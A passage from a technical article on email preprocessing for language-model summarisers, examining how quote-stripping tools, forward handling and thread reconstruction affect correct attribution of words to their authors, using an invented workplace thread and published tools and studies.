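If a tool deletes the quoted text from Dana's forward, the model receives only "See below. Works for me." It then can't mistake Omar's sentence for Dana's and report that Dana cancelled the review. But Lee also can't learn from the summary that anyone cancelled it, that the budget has to wait for the audit, that Priya offered Dana the room, or what Dana was approving.

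Stripping could even replace a false cancellation with a false confirmation. Dana's subject line is "FW: Thursday's review", and langmail puts the subject above the text it gives the model. A model could reasonably conclude from that subject and "Works for me" that Dana is happy to attend on Thursday. The evidence against that conclusion would no longer be in the input.

GitHub's parser deletes Priya's forwarded email because it classifies the email as part of Dana's signature. It treats a line that begins with two dashes and follows a blank line as the start of a signature, and "---------- Forwarded message" fits that rule.

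### Why langmail keeps forwards

langmail's developers meant to keep forwarded text. A comment in the langmail code explains that a quoted reply repeats what the reader has already seen, whereas a forwarded message "carries new information". That is exactly Lee's position. Other vendors choose differently. Bird, for instance, advertises that its inboxes for agents strip "quoted text and forwarded chains" automatically.

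The rules don't fully carry out the intention. langmail has no pattern for the dashed "Forwarded message" line, so it doesn't cut there. But it does cut at a From and Sent block anywhere in the email, and that block looks the same whether Dana is replying or forwarding. In the dashed version, langmail keeps Priya's message but cuts at "On Monday, Omar wrote:", because that line matches another pattern. Lee's summary could then mention the offer of the room but not the cancellation that made the room free.

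When langmail keeps a forward, the model can still misread the forwarded text as the sender's own words. Suppose Dana had forwarded Omar's email on its own. The langmail README shows that the model receives one "FROM:" line with the sender's name, a few other fields, and then all the content together. "FROM: Dana" would therefore appear above "I have to cancel Thursday's review." If Omar's name survived, it would be in the quoted header block inside the content, where the model could overlook it just as it could before any cleaning.

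It is unclear whether langmail still works this way. The README for version 0.11.2 lists forwarded messages among the content it removes, which contradicts the comment in version 0.8.0. Langmail's developers may have changed the rule, or the README may be loosely worded. A developer who depends on forwarded text can check by running a few forwards through the installed version.

AgentMail warns its customers about the same problem. Its extraction can drop a forwarded email and keep only the note above it, depending on the sender's mail program, so the company recommends that agents handling forwards read the full text. The full text includes Omar's decision, but the model then sees his words in an email from Dana again.

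### Other ways the cut goes wrong

Inline replies are the worst case for a program that deletes everything after the first mark. Priya's reply begins with "On Monday, Omar wrote:", so langmail finds a match at the start. When that happens, it keeps the text from the first line without a ">" to the next quoted line. Here that first line is the attribution line itself, so langmail keeps it and discards Priya's question. The model receives only "On Monday, Omar wrote:" as Priya's email.

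GitHub's parser does better because it starts from the bottom. It hides Omar's second sentence, then finds Priya's question and keeps everything above it. Debian's *email_reply_parser_test.rb*, the code's test file, includes an inline reply in which the quoted lines above the answers must be kept. The drawback is that Omar's first sentence stays in Priya's email, although it keeps its ">" and his name.

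AgentMail leaves inline replies whole in the plain-text version of an email's body but cuts the HTML version at the first quotation, so a developer gets Priya's question only by requesting the plain text.

Even when a tool removes exactly the quoted text, it can leave an answer without its question. Mailgun gives the example of a man who answers "Yes I can" below a quoted line asking whether he can present his report an hour later. Without that line, the email shows only that he agreed to something, and a model may connect his answer to whatever else the email mentions.

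Attribution lines in languages other than English cause a different error. According to its README, GitHub's parser looks for the English words "on" and "wrote". If Priya's mail program were in Portuguese, the line above Omar's words would end with "Omar escreveu:". The parser would delete his sentences because they have ">" marks, but it would leave that line at the end of her email. If a developer then pasted the next message underneath, "Omar escreveu:" would appear to introduce it.

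langmail recognises English, German, French and Spanish attribution lines but not Portuguese ones. Its rule for ">" marks needs a blank line directly above them, and in Priya's email the attribution line is there instead. It would therefore delete nothing. Many developers have met this problem. Jalan (2015), a developer of the forum software Discourse, found that almost every bug in its handling of email replies came down to GitHub's library. By February 2016 Discourse had replaced it with a tool that recognised attribution lines in six languages. Crisp's *Email Reply Parser*, another descendant, covers about ten, and AgentMail names ten besides English.

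Sometimes the marks are there but the quotation isn't. Omar could write:

```
The audit file is on its way.

From: Leeds office
Sent: Friday, by courier

Please don't approve the budget until it arrives.
```

langmail would take the two middle lines for a quoted header block and keep only the first sentence. Omar's instruction about the budget would disappear, although he wrote every word. A line such as "Here is what the auditor wrote:" has the same effect, because one of langmail's patterns accepts almost any line of moderate length that ends in "wrote:".

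Lists can trigger the signature rules. Discourse users noticed that GitHub's parser deleted everything below a line that began with a dash with no space after it. If Omar wrote "Two changes:", left a blank line and then listed "-Thursday's review is off" and "-The budget waits for the audit", only "Two changes:" would remain. The parser's test file now includes a bulleted list that the parser must keep, but its bullets have a space after each dash.

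Finally, a quotation may have no mark. Dana could paste "I won't approve the budget before the audit" into a new email without saying where it came from. Rules that depend on marks would delete nothing, and the model would receive the sentence as hers. An extended version of GitHub's parser, described on Code Climate, lets users add rules for earlier conversation that a mail program failed to mark. These rules can match the format of a particular program, but they can't recognise a pasted sentence. To do that, the software would have to compare Dana's email with Omar's.

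All these rules also need line breaks, so stripping, like zoning, has to happen before flattening. In the flattened version of Dana's forward, no line begins with "From:" or "On Monday", so langmail would leave the whole thread in place.

### What the published figures cover

Mailgun tested Talon's signature detector on 2,912 lines. Mailgun reported that it recognised 954 of the 1,030 signature lines and mistook 147 of the other 1,882 for signatures, an accuracy of 92%. For a summary, those 147 mistakes are more serious than the 76 missed signature lines, because a program that deletes signatures would also delete about one in 13 of the lines it should keep. Mailgun trained and tested the detector on different parts of the same collection, so its accuracy may be lower on mail from another source, as the zoning programs' scores often were.

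This test doesn't cover quotations. AgentMail's *AI summarizer for email threads* gives a figure for them, reporting that Talon's reply extraction scored 93.8% on 64 test cases, presumably 60 correct. AgentMail doesn't say who ran the 64-case test, what the emails looked like or what counted as correct. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 85% and 98%.

The figure may not apply to AgentMail's current product either. AgentMail's earlier developer instructions credited its extraction to Talon, but its current documentation describes its own pattern-matching package, agentextract. The company mentions a benchmark of agentextract against Talon, which would be a vendor's test of its own software.

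GitHub's parser comes with 23 tests, most of them on sample emails. They confirm that the parser still handles cases that once caused trouble, but they don't measure how often it fails on other emails. Microsoft's description of uniqueBody includes no accuracy figure. Nylas, whose cleaning service also removes quoted text, advises developers in *what is an email parser* to spot-check the results on real mail before relying on them.

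Nobody appears to have published an independent comparison of how well these tools handle quoted text. A useful one would count the quoted words a tool leaves in separately from the new words it deletes. Leftover quoted text can make Dana appear to have cancelled a meeting when she was only quoting someone else, while deleting her new text can hide her objection.

### When deletion is safe

GitHub's original use of its parser was safe. When someone replies by email to a comment on GitHub, the web page already shows the discussion, with each comment under its author's name, so deleting the quotation only removes a second copy.

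An email summariser can recreate those conditions by giving the model each earlier message separately, under its sender's name. This would work for Priya's reply in Omar's mailbox, where the model would receive the cancellation once, as Omar's email, and the question about the room once, as Priya's. It would not work in Lee's mailbox, because Lee has both messages only in Dana's forward.

The collaborative email program Missive comes close to a workable rule. It removes quoted history from every message except the first before giving the thread to the model, according to *How to summarize long email threads using AI* (Tang, 2026). Dana's forward is the first message in Lee's thread, so Missive should keep it whole. The model would still have to work out that Omar wrote the cancellation, but the input would at least include it. The rule works less well when a forward arrives later, like the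 leaked pricing discussion at message 7 of the sales thread. If Missive treats forwarded text as quoted history, it would delete the only copy that some recipients have.

The model needs to be given every message and told who sent each one. Nylas' sample code cleans each message in a thread and joins the results with blank lines, without adding the senders' names. For the invented thread, the model would receive "I have to cancel Thursday's review. I won't approve the budget before the audit.", then "Thanks. Could Dana use the room instead?", then "See below. Works for me." If the cleaning also removed Priya's signature, the only name left in the text would be Dana's, whereas the raw forward contained "Omar wrote:".

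AgentMail's sample code puts the sender's name before each message, which is much safer. But the code uses the full body when no extracted text is available, and it treats an empty result as unavailable. If Dana had forwarded the thread without a note and the extraction had left nothing, the whole thread would appear after her name. AgentMail's documentation doesn't make clear whether extraction can return an empty result.

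A long thread may also be incomplete without anyone noticing. AgentMail delivers threads in pages, with the newest messages on the first page. A program that reads only that page and strips the quotations sees neither the older emails nor the quoted copies of them. AgentMail also suggests summarising or dropping old messages to save space, but if Omar's email is dropped, stripping Priya's quotation of it can remove the only remaining copy.

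Before deleting a quoted passage, software could check whether the messages it is about to give the model include the same words under their author's name. If they do, it can delete the copy. If not, it should keep the passage and say who wrote it. It should also keep the text quoted in inline replies, even when every original is present, because only the reply shows which question "Yes I can" answers.

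## Rebuilding the thread so that each passage keeps its author

Thread reconstruction recovers each message in a conversation, its author and its position in the order, and deletes a quoted passage only when the mailbox holds the original. Standards, program code and research papers provide strong evidence of how the individual steps work, but very little on whether reconstruction helps a language model attribute words to the right person.

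The procedure has five steps:

1. Link the stored messages using the IDs in their In-Reply-To and References fields.
2. Split each body into passages, separating new text from quoted and forwarded text.
3. Search the linked messages for the original of each quoted passage.
4. If a stored message contains the passage as new text, credit it to that message's sender and discard the copy. Otherwise keep the copy, with the name from the attribution line or quoted header block.
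5. Give the model one entry for each passage, oldest first, with its author, date and source.

This combines methods from several sources, none of which tested all five steps together.

### Linking the messages

*message threading* (Zawinski, 1997) describes how Netscape's mail program worked out which message answers which. *RFC 5256* (Crispin and Murchison, 2008) adapts the method for mail servers. mail-threading, a current software library, still follows both.

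The algorithm first reads a message's References field, which should list its ancestors from oldest to newest. It makes each one the parent of the next, and the last one the parent of the message itself. If References has no valid ID, the algorithm takes the first valid ID in In-Reply-To and ignores the rest, because some mail programs have put email addresses in that field and software can't reliably tell those from message IDs. Mail programs don't have to include any of these fields, as MozillaWiki's *MailNews:Message Threading* points out.

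The algorithm also groups threads by subject, after removing prefixes such as "RE:" and "FW:". If Omar holds a review every Thursday, grouping by subject could put last week's emails in the same thread as this week's. A reconstruction tool should treat a link by subject as a guess.

When References lists a message that the mailbox doesn't contain, the algorithm creates a placeholder for it. If Dana's program copied the References field into her forward, Lee's mailbox would get placeholders for Omar's and Priya's messages, each with an ID but no text. Crispin and Murchison remove such placeholders at a later step, leaving only Dana's email. Keeping them would be better for establishing authorship, since they show that there are two earlier messages Lee doesn't have.

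### Matching a quotation to its original

Zoning programs and quotation rules handle the second step. In a forum post, *Extracting new message content from the API (existing solutions?)*, the developer rogier (2026) calls forwards the worst case, because some mail programs wrap the whole forwarded message in a single "blockquote" element. If Dana's program did that, Priya's and Omar's words would be in the same element, and the software would have to use the names inside it to find the boundary between them.

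Legal review software, which helps lawyers sort large collections of email, then has to match these passages across many mailboxes. Reveal, one such product, splits each email into the messages it contains and treats two of them as the same if four things agree:

- a code computed from the text, which changes if any character changes
- the sender, after the software has merged nicknames and alternative addresses
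- the subject, without "RE:" or "FWD:"
- the date and time, to within two hours

Mail programs often reformat what they quote, so once Reveal has put two emails in the same thread, it accepts small differences in the text. It compares fingerprints that typically have five parts. All five must match for a message under 200 characters, but four are enough for a longer one.

Omar's message has 80 characters, so it would need all five. In a long message, an edit might change only one part of the fingerprint, and the software could accept "I will approve the budget" as a copy of "I won't approve the budget". The model should therefore get the original's wording, not the copy's, when the original is available.

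Matching by time is difficult because a quoted header block often gives a time without a time zone. If Omar and Priya work in different time zones, the time in Priya's quotation could differ by several hours from the time on Omar's original email. A line such as "On Monday, Omar wrote:" gives no time or subject, so the match would have to rely on the name and the text, ideally with a References link between the two emails.

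The program also has to match the passage to an email that contains it as new text. Dana's mailbox contains the cancellation three times, but only Omar's email has it as new text. A program that stopped at the first match could easily choose Priya's copy and credit her with writing it.

Matching a reply's text against earlier emails can repair some of the damage that mail programs do. In the badly wrapped reply, "before the audit." lost a quote mark and looked like Priya's own words. Comparing the reply with Omar's email would show that the phrase completes his sentence. But software can't match very short passages to their authors by text alone, since "Works for me" probably appears in many people's emails.

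If Dana pasted a sentence from Omar's email without marking it as quoted, the software can find the matching words but can't tell whether she was quoting him or taking the same position herself. The label should state only what the software found, for example "in Dana's email, identical to Omar's on Monday".

### The same thread in two mailboxes

Priya has Omar's email in her inbox and her own reply in her sent mail. The quoted copy in her reply matches his original, so the software discards it and gives the model two entries:

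```
1. Omar, Monday
   I have to cancel Thursday's review. I won't approve the
   budget before the audit.
   Source: Omar's email

2. Priya, Tuesday 10:12, replying to 1
   Thanks. Could Dana use the room instead?
   Source: Priya's email
```

Lee has only Dana's forward. The software finds no originals and has to use the names in the body:

```
1. Omar, Monday
   I have to cancel Thursday's review. I won't approve the
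   budget before the audit.
   Source: quoted in Dana's forward, original not found

2. Priya, Tuesday 10:12, replying to 1
   Thanks. Could Dana use the room instead?
   Source: Dana's forward, original not found

3. Dana, Wednesday
   See below. Works for me.
   Source: Dana's email
```

Both versions name Omar, but on different evidence. In Priya's mailbox, his name comes from the From header of a separate email, which Dana can't change. This isn't proof, because senders can forge From headers. In Lee's mailbox, his name comes from the words "Omar wrote:", which Priya could have edited when she replied, or Dana when she forwarded the thread. Either could also have changed the text quoted from him.

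If Lee and Omar work for the same company, a service with access to every mailbox could compare the forward with Omar's original, but it would have to avoid showing Lee anything Dana deliberately left out.

### "According to the message Dana forwarded"

A summary for Priya can simply say that Omar cancelled the review. Lee's should say where the information comes from:

> According to the message Dana forwarded, Omar cancelled Thursday's review and won't approve the budget before the audit. Priya asked whether Dana could use the room instead. Dana wrote that it works for her, probably meaning the room.

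The opening phrase allows for changes by Priya or Dana without suggesting that either made any, and it needs to appear only once. "Dana says Omar cancelled the review" is shorter but misleading, because Dana didn't say that. If the attribution line were missing too, the summary could say, "According to the message Dana forwarded, someone earlier in the thread cancelled the review."

Most forwarded messages are genuine, and readers may stop noticing a phrase that appears in every summary of them. The phrase matters most when the forwarded words approve a payment or commit someone to a deadline. The summary could then also suggest asking the original author to confirm them.

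A summary should also mention the act of forwarding. *We Found a Failure Mode in AI Summarization* (Independent-Diver929, 2026) describes an approval email, a forwarded copy of it and an invoice that referred to it. According to the post, an ordinary summariser tends to merge the three into one event, although the forward recorded doubts that arose after the approval. This is an anecdote from someone promoting their own system, but it is right to treat the forward as a separate event. Matching software that removes the quoted copy from a forward still has to keep the new note above it.

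### Fragments instead of whole emails

The In-Reply-To header can show that Priya's email answers Omar's, but not which line each of her inline comments answers. Carenini, Ng and Zhou (2007) represent these links between passages with a fragment quotation graph in *Summarizing Email Conversations with Clue Words*.

Their software first cuts each email wherever the quote depth changes. It then compares all the pieces and, where two of them overlap only partly, cuts them again. Every distinct fragment becomes one node in the graph, however many emails repeat it. In a real conversation that they print, the fifth email contains a block of new text, and the sixth answers it in two places:

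```
Email 5        Email 6
g              > g
h              i
               > h
               j
```

Email 5 alone gives no reason to separate g from h. The cut appears only when the software compares the two emails.

To draw the links, Carenini and colleagues assume that new text may answer the quoted text directly above or below it. Here, i gets links to g and h, and j gets one to h. The software then removes links that others already imply. For example, if c answers b and b answers a, it removes any direct link from c to a.

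For Priya's inline reply, the graph would have three nodes, because her question splits Omar's message in two. It would correctly link her question to his sentence about the review, but it would also wrongly link it to his sentence about the budget, which had nothing to do with her offering Dana the room. The graph would still keep her words separate from his.

The nodes have no author labels. If a fragment is new text in a stored email, the label is easy to add because the author is that email's sender. This doesn't work for what Carenini and colleagues call hidden emails, which survive only as quotations in other messages. In Lee's mailbox, all of Omar's and Priya's words come from hidden emails. The method also requires a ">" or similar mark on every quoted line. Office mail often lacks these marks, so a tool for it would first need a zoning program to find the quotations.

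### Choosing sentences by clue words

Carenini and colleagues used the graph to choose which sentences to copy into a summary. They call a word a clue word if it also appears in a fragment that answers the current one or that the current one answers. Common words such as "the" don't count, and different forms of a word, such as "settle" and "settlement", count as the same. The score of word w in fragment F is

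score(w, F) = occurrences of w in the fragments F answers + occurrences of w in the fragments that answer F

A sentence's score is the sum of its words' scores, and the highest-scoring sentences form the summary. In one Enron exchange about a legal settlement, a sentence scores 3 because "liquidity" appears once in the neighbouring fragment and forms of "settle" appear twice.

In the invented thread, every sentence scores zero because neither Priya nor Dana repeats any of Omar's main words. The method needs longer conversations, and the researchers tested it only on conversations with at least four emails.

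For the first test, 25 students picked the most important sentences in 20 Enron conversations, with five students working on each conversation. Most of them agreed on 88 of the 741 sentences. About 16 of those (18%) came from hidden emails, which the mailbox preserves only as quotations. A tool that deleted all quoted text would have lost them. The sample is small, but it shows that quoted text can be essential.

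The researchers also replaced the links in the graph with random ones. Summaries based on the real links matched the students' choices better at every length, which is evidence that the reply structure helps identify important sentences.

In *Summarizing Emails with Conversational Cohesion and Subjectivity*, Carenini, Ng and Zhou (2008) extended the work to 39 Enron conversations with 1,394 sentences, and recruited 50 people to choose the important sentences. They now linked individual sentences instead of fragments. They scored each summary against the best possible one of the same length, so a perfect summary would get 1.

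| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Clue words and a list of opinion words | 0.65 |
| Clue words | 0.60 |
| Words with related meanings | 0.57 |
| Cosine similarity, a standard measure of shared vocabulary | 0.39 |

Carenini and colleagues suggest that people answering an email tend to reuse its words, whereas professional writers often avoid repetition.

Neither study measured whether readers could tell who had written the selected sentences. Copying a sentence avoids rewording errors, but it also copies the word "I". If a summary of Dana's forward consisted of "I have to cancel Thursday's review", Lee would naturally read it as Dana's statement, so each copied sentence still needs its author's name beside it.

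### langmail's thread-history mode

langmail, one of the quote-stripping tools, has an optional mode that keeps earlier messages. It works on one email at a time and doesn't compare quotations with stored originals. If Priya's reply came from Gmail, the model would receive roughly this, leaving out the other header fields and her signature:

```
FROM: Priya
CONTENT:
Thanks. Could Dana use the room instead?

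---

THREAD HISTORY:

[?] On Monday, Omar wrote
I have to cancel Thursday's review. I won't approve the
budget before the audit.
```

The question mark stands for a date that the program couldn't read. In version 0.9.0, the English rule matches a line such as "On Fri, 27 Feb 2026 at 09:16, Omar wrote:". If the month comes before the day, as in American dates, the rule fails and the program prints the whole attribution line instead of the name. The output is untidy, but a model can still identify who wrote the passage.

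Other weaknesses in the code matter more for authorship. (These results come from reading version 0.9.0, not from running it.)

The program looks only for "blockquote" elements and skips any without an attribution line in Gmail's markup. In Dana's forward, Priya's message sits under a quoted header block, so it would get no entry. If Omar's quoted message inside it still had Gmail's markup, the model would receive his cancellation and Dana's "Works for me", but not the question Dana was probably answering. Dana would then seem to approve of the cancellation.

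To avoid repeats, langmail also drops a quoted message if its text is identical to one it has already kept, without checking who wrote it. If Omar and Priya had each replied "Approved.", only the more recent approval would appear in the history. Comparing the name as well as the text would fix this.

Inline replies come out in the wrong order because the program treats the first quotation it finds as the newest and reverses the list at the end. If Priya's reply quotes Omar's two sentences in separate containers, the program attributes both to him but puts the second one, about the budget, first.

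langmail's tests for this mode use one sample email, a German exchange about booking a venue, with three earlier messages. They check that each message appears once, in order and without its signature. They don't give the result to a language model.

### Author labels from the sending program

Software would have less to reconstruct if mail programs recorded the author of each quotation. The draft format by Tao and colleagues does this. In one of its examples, which has the same structure as Dana's forward, Alice writes to Bob, Bob replies with a copy to Carol, and Carol forwards his reply to Dave. Carol's email records the sender's address and Message-ID of each quoted message. A program that has the original message could find it by ID without comparing text.

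In the inline reply example, the quotation that resumes after the comment has its own record, which points to the original message. In Priya's inline reply, such a record would keep Omar's name on the sentence about the budget, unlike her own bracketed label.

The format could also produce wrong labels while people are still adopting it. Tao and colleagues recommend that programs not analyse older quotations that lack these records, and that they treat such a message as if it quoted nothing. Suppose Dana's program supported the format and Priya's didn't. Dana's forward would label everything in Priya's email as Priya's, including Omar's cancellation. A summariser that used only the records would report that Priya had cancelled the review, although "On Monday, Omar wrote:" was still in the text.

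The records also come from the forwarder's program, so Lee would still need the phrase "according to the message Dana forwarded".

### Keeping only the longest email

Some systems remove repeated text by keeping the longest email and dropping the shorter ones inside it, which is the opposite of reconstruction. Ryan, Xu and colleagues (2025) did this to build *EnronQA*, a collection of 528,304 questions for testing systems that search private documents. They started with 517,401 Enron emails, removed near-duplicates, and then removed another 35,339 emails whose full text appeared inside another email.

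If they had applied this second step to the invented thread, it could have removed Omar's email because Priya's reply contained it, and Priya's reply because Dana's forward contained it. Dana's email would remain, with her name in the From header. A system that cleaned a real archive this way would put all its users in Lee's position, even those who had received the originals.

The near-duplicate step carries a similar risk. It treats two emails as copies if they share at least 90% of their combined text. A reply that adds 50 words to a quoted 450-word email is roughly at that limit, so the software could remove either the original or the reply. A later filter removes emails of fewer than 50 words. Omar's email has 14, so this filter would remove it even if the earlier steps had kept it, but could keep a longer email that quotes it.

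Ryan and colleagues don't discuss authorship when they describe removing emails contained in other emails, so the effect on attribution is inferred. Removing them is reasonable for a search benchmark, where repeated text makes it unclear which email a question is about, but it would be a poor way to prepare an archive for questions such as "Who cancelled Thursday's review?"

Reveal uses the same principle for legal review. It calls an email that contains all the text of a thread "inclusive" and the emails inside it redundant. A thread can have several inclusive emails if the conversation splits. Dana's forward would be the inclusive email of the invented thread.

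The software stores the sender of every message it finds inside an email and links each redundant email to the inclusive one. But if a law firm later exports only the inclusive emails and gives a summariser their plain text under a single From header, the summariser may attribute every passage to that sender. Other legal products may handle this differently.

Keeping the longest email takes no less space than reconstructing the thread. In a fully quoted thread, the last email is about as long as all the original emails combined without their quotations, and each original still has its own From header. Keeping the longest email makes sense only for passages whose originals are missing.

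### Evidence that author labels help

iGPT's comparison of raw and structured input is the closest thing to a direct test on email, but it can't separate the effect of author labels from that of the other changes. Xu and colleagues isolated speaker labels and found a large effect, though the conversations they used lacked the other clues that an email thread usually has.

A test comparing quote stripping with reconstruction should include forwards like Lee's, where the two methods give the model different information. Scorers could count both wrong names and summaries that leave out a decision that appears only in the forwarded text.
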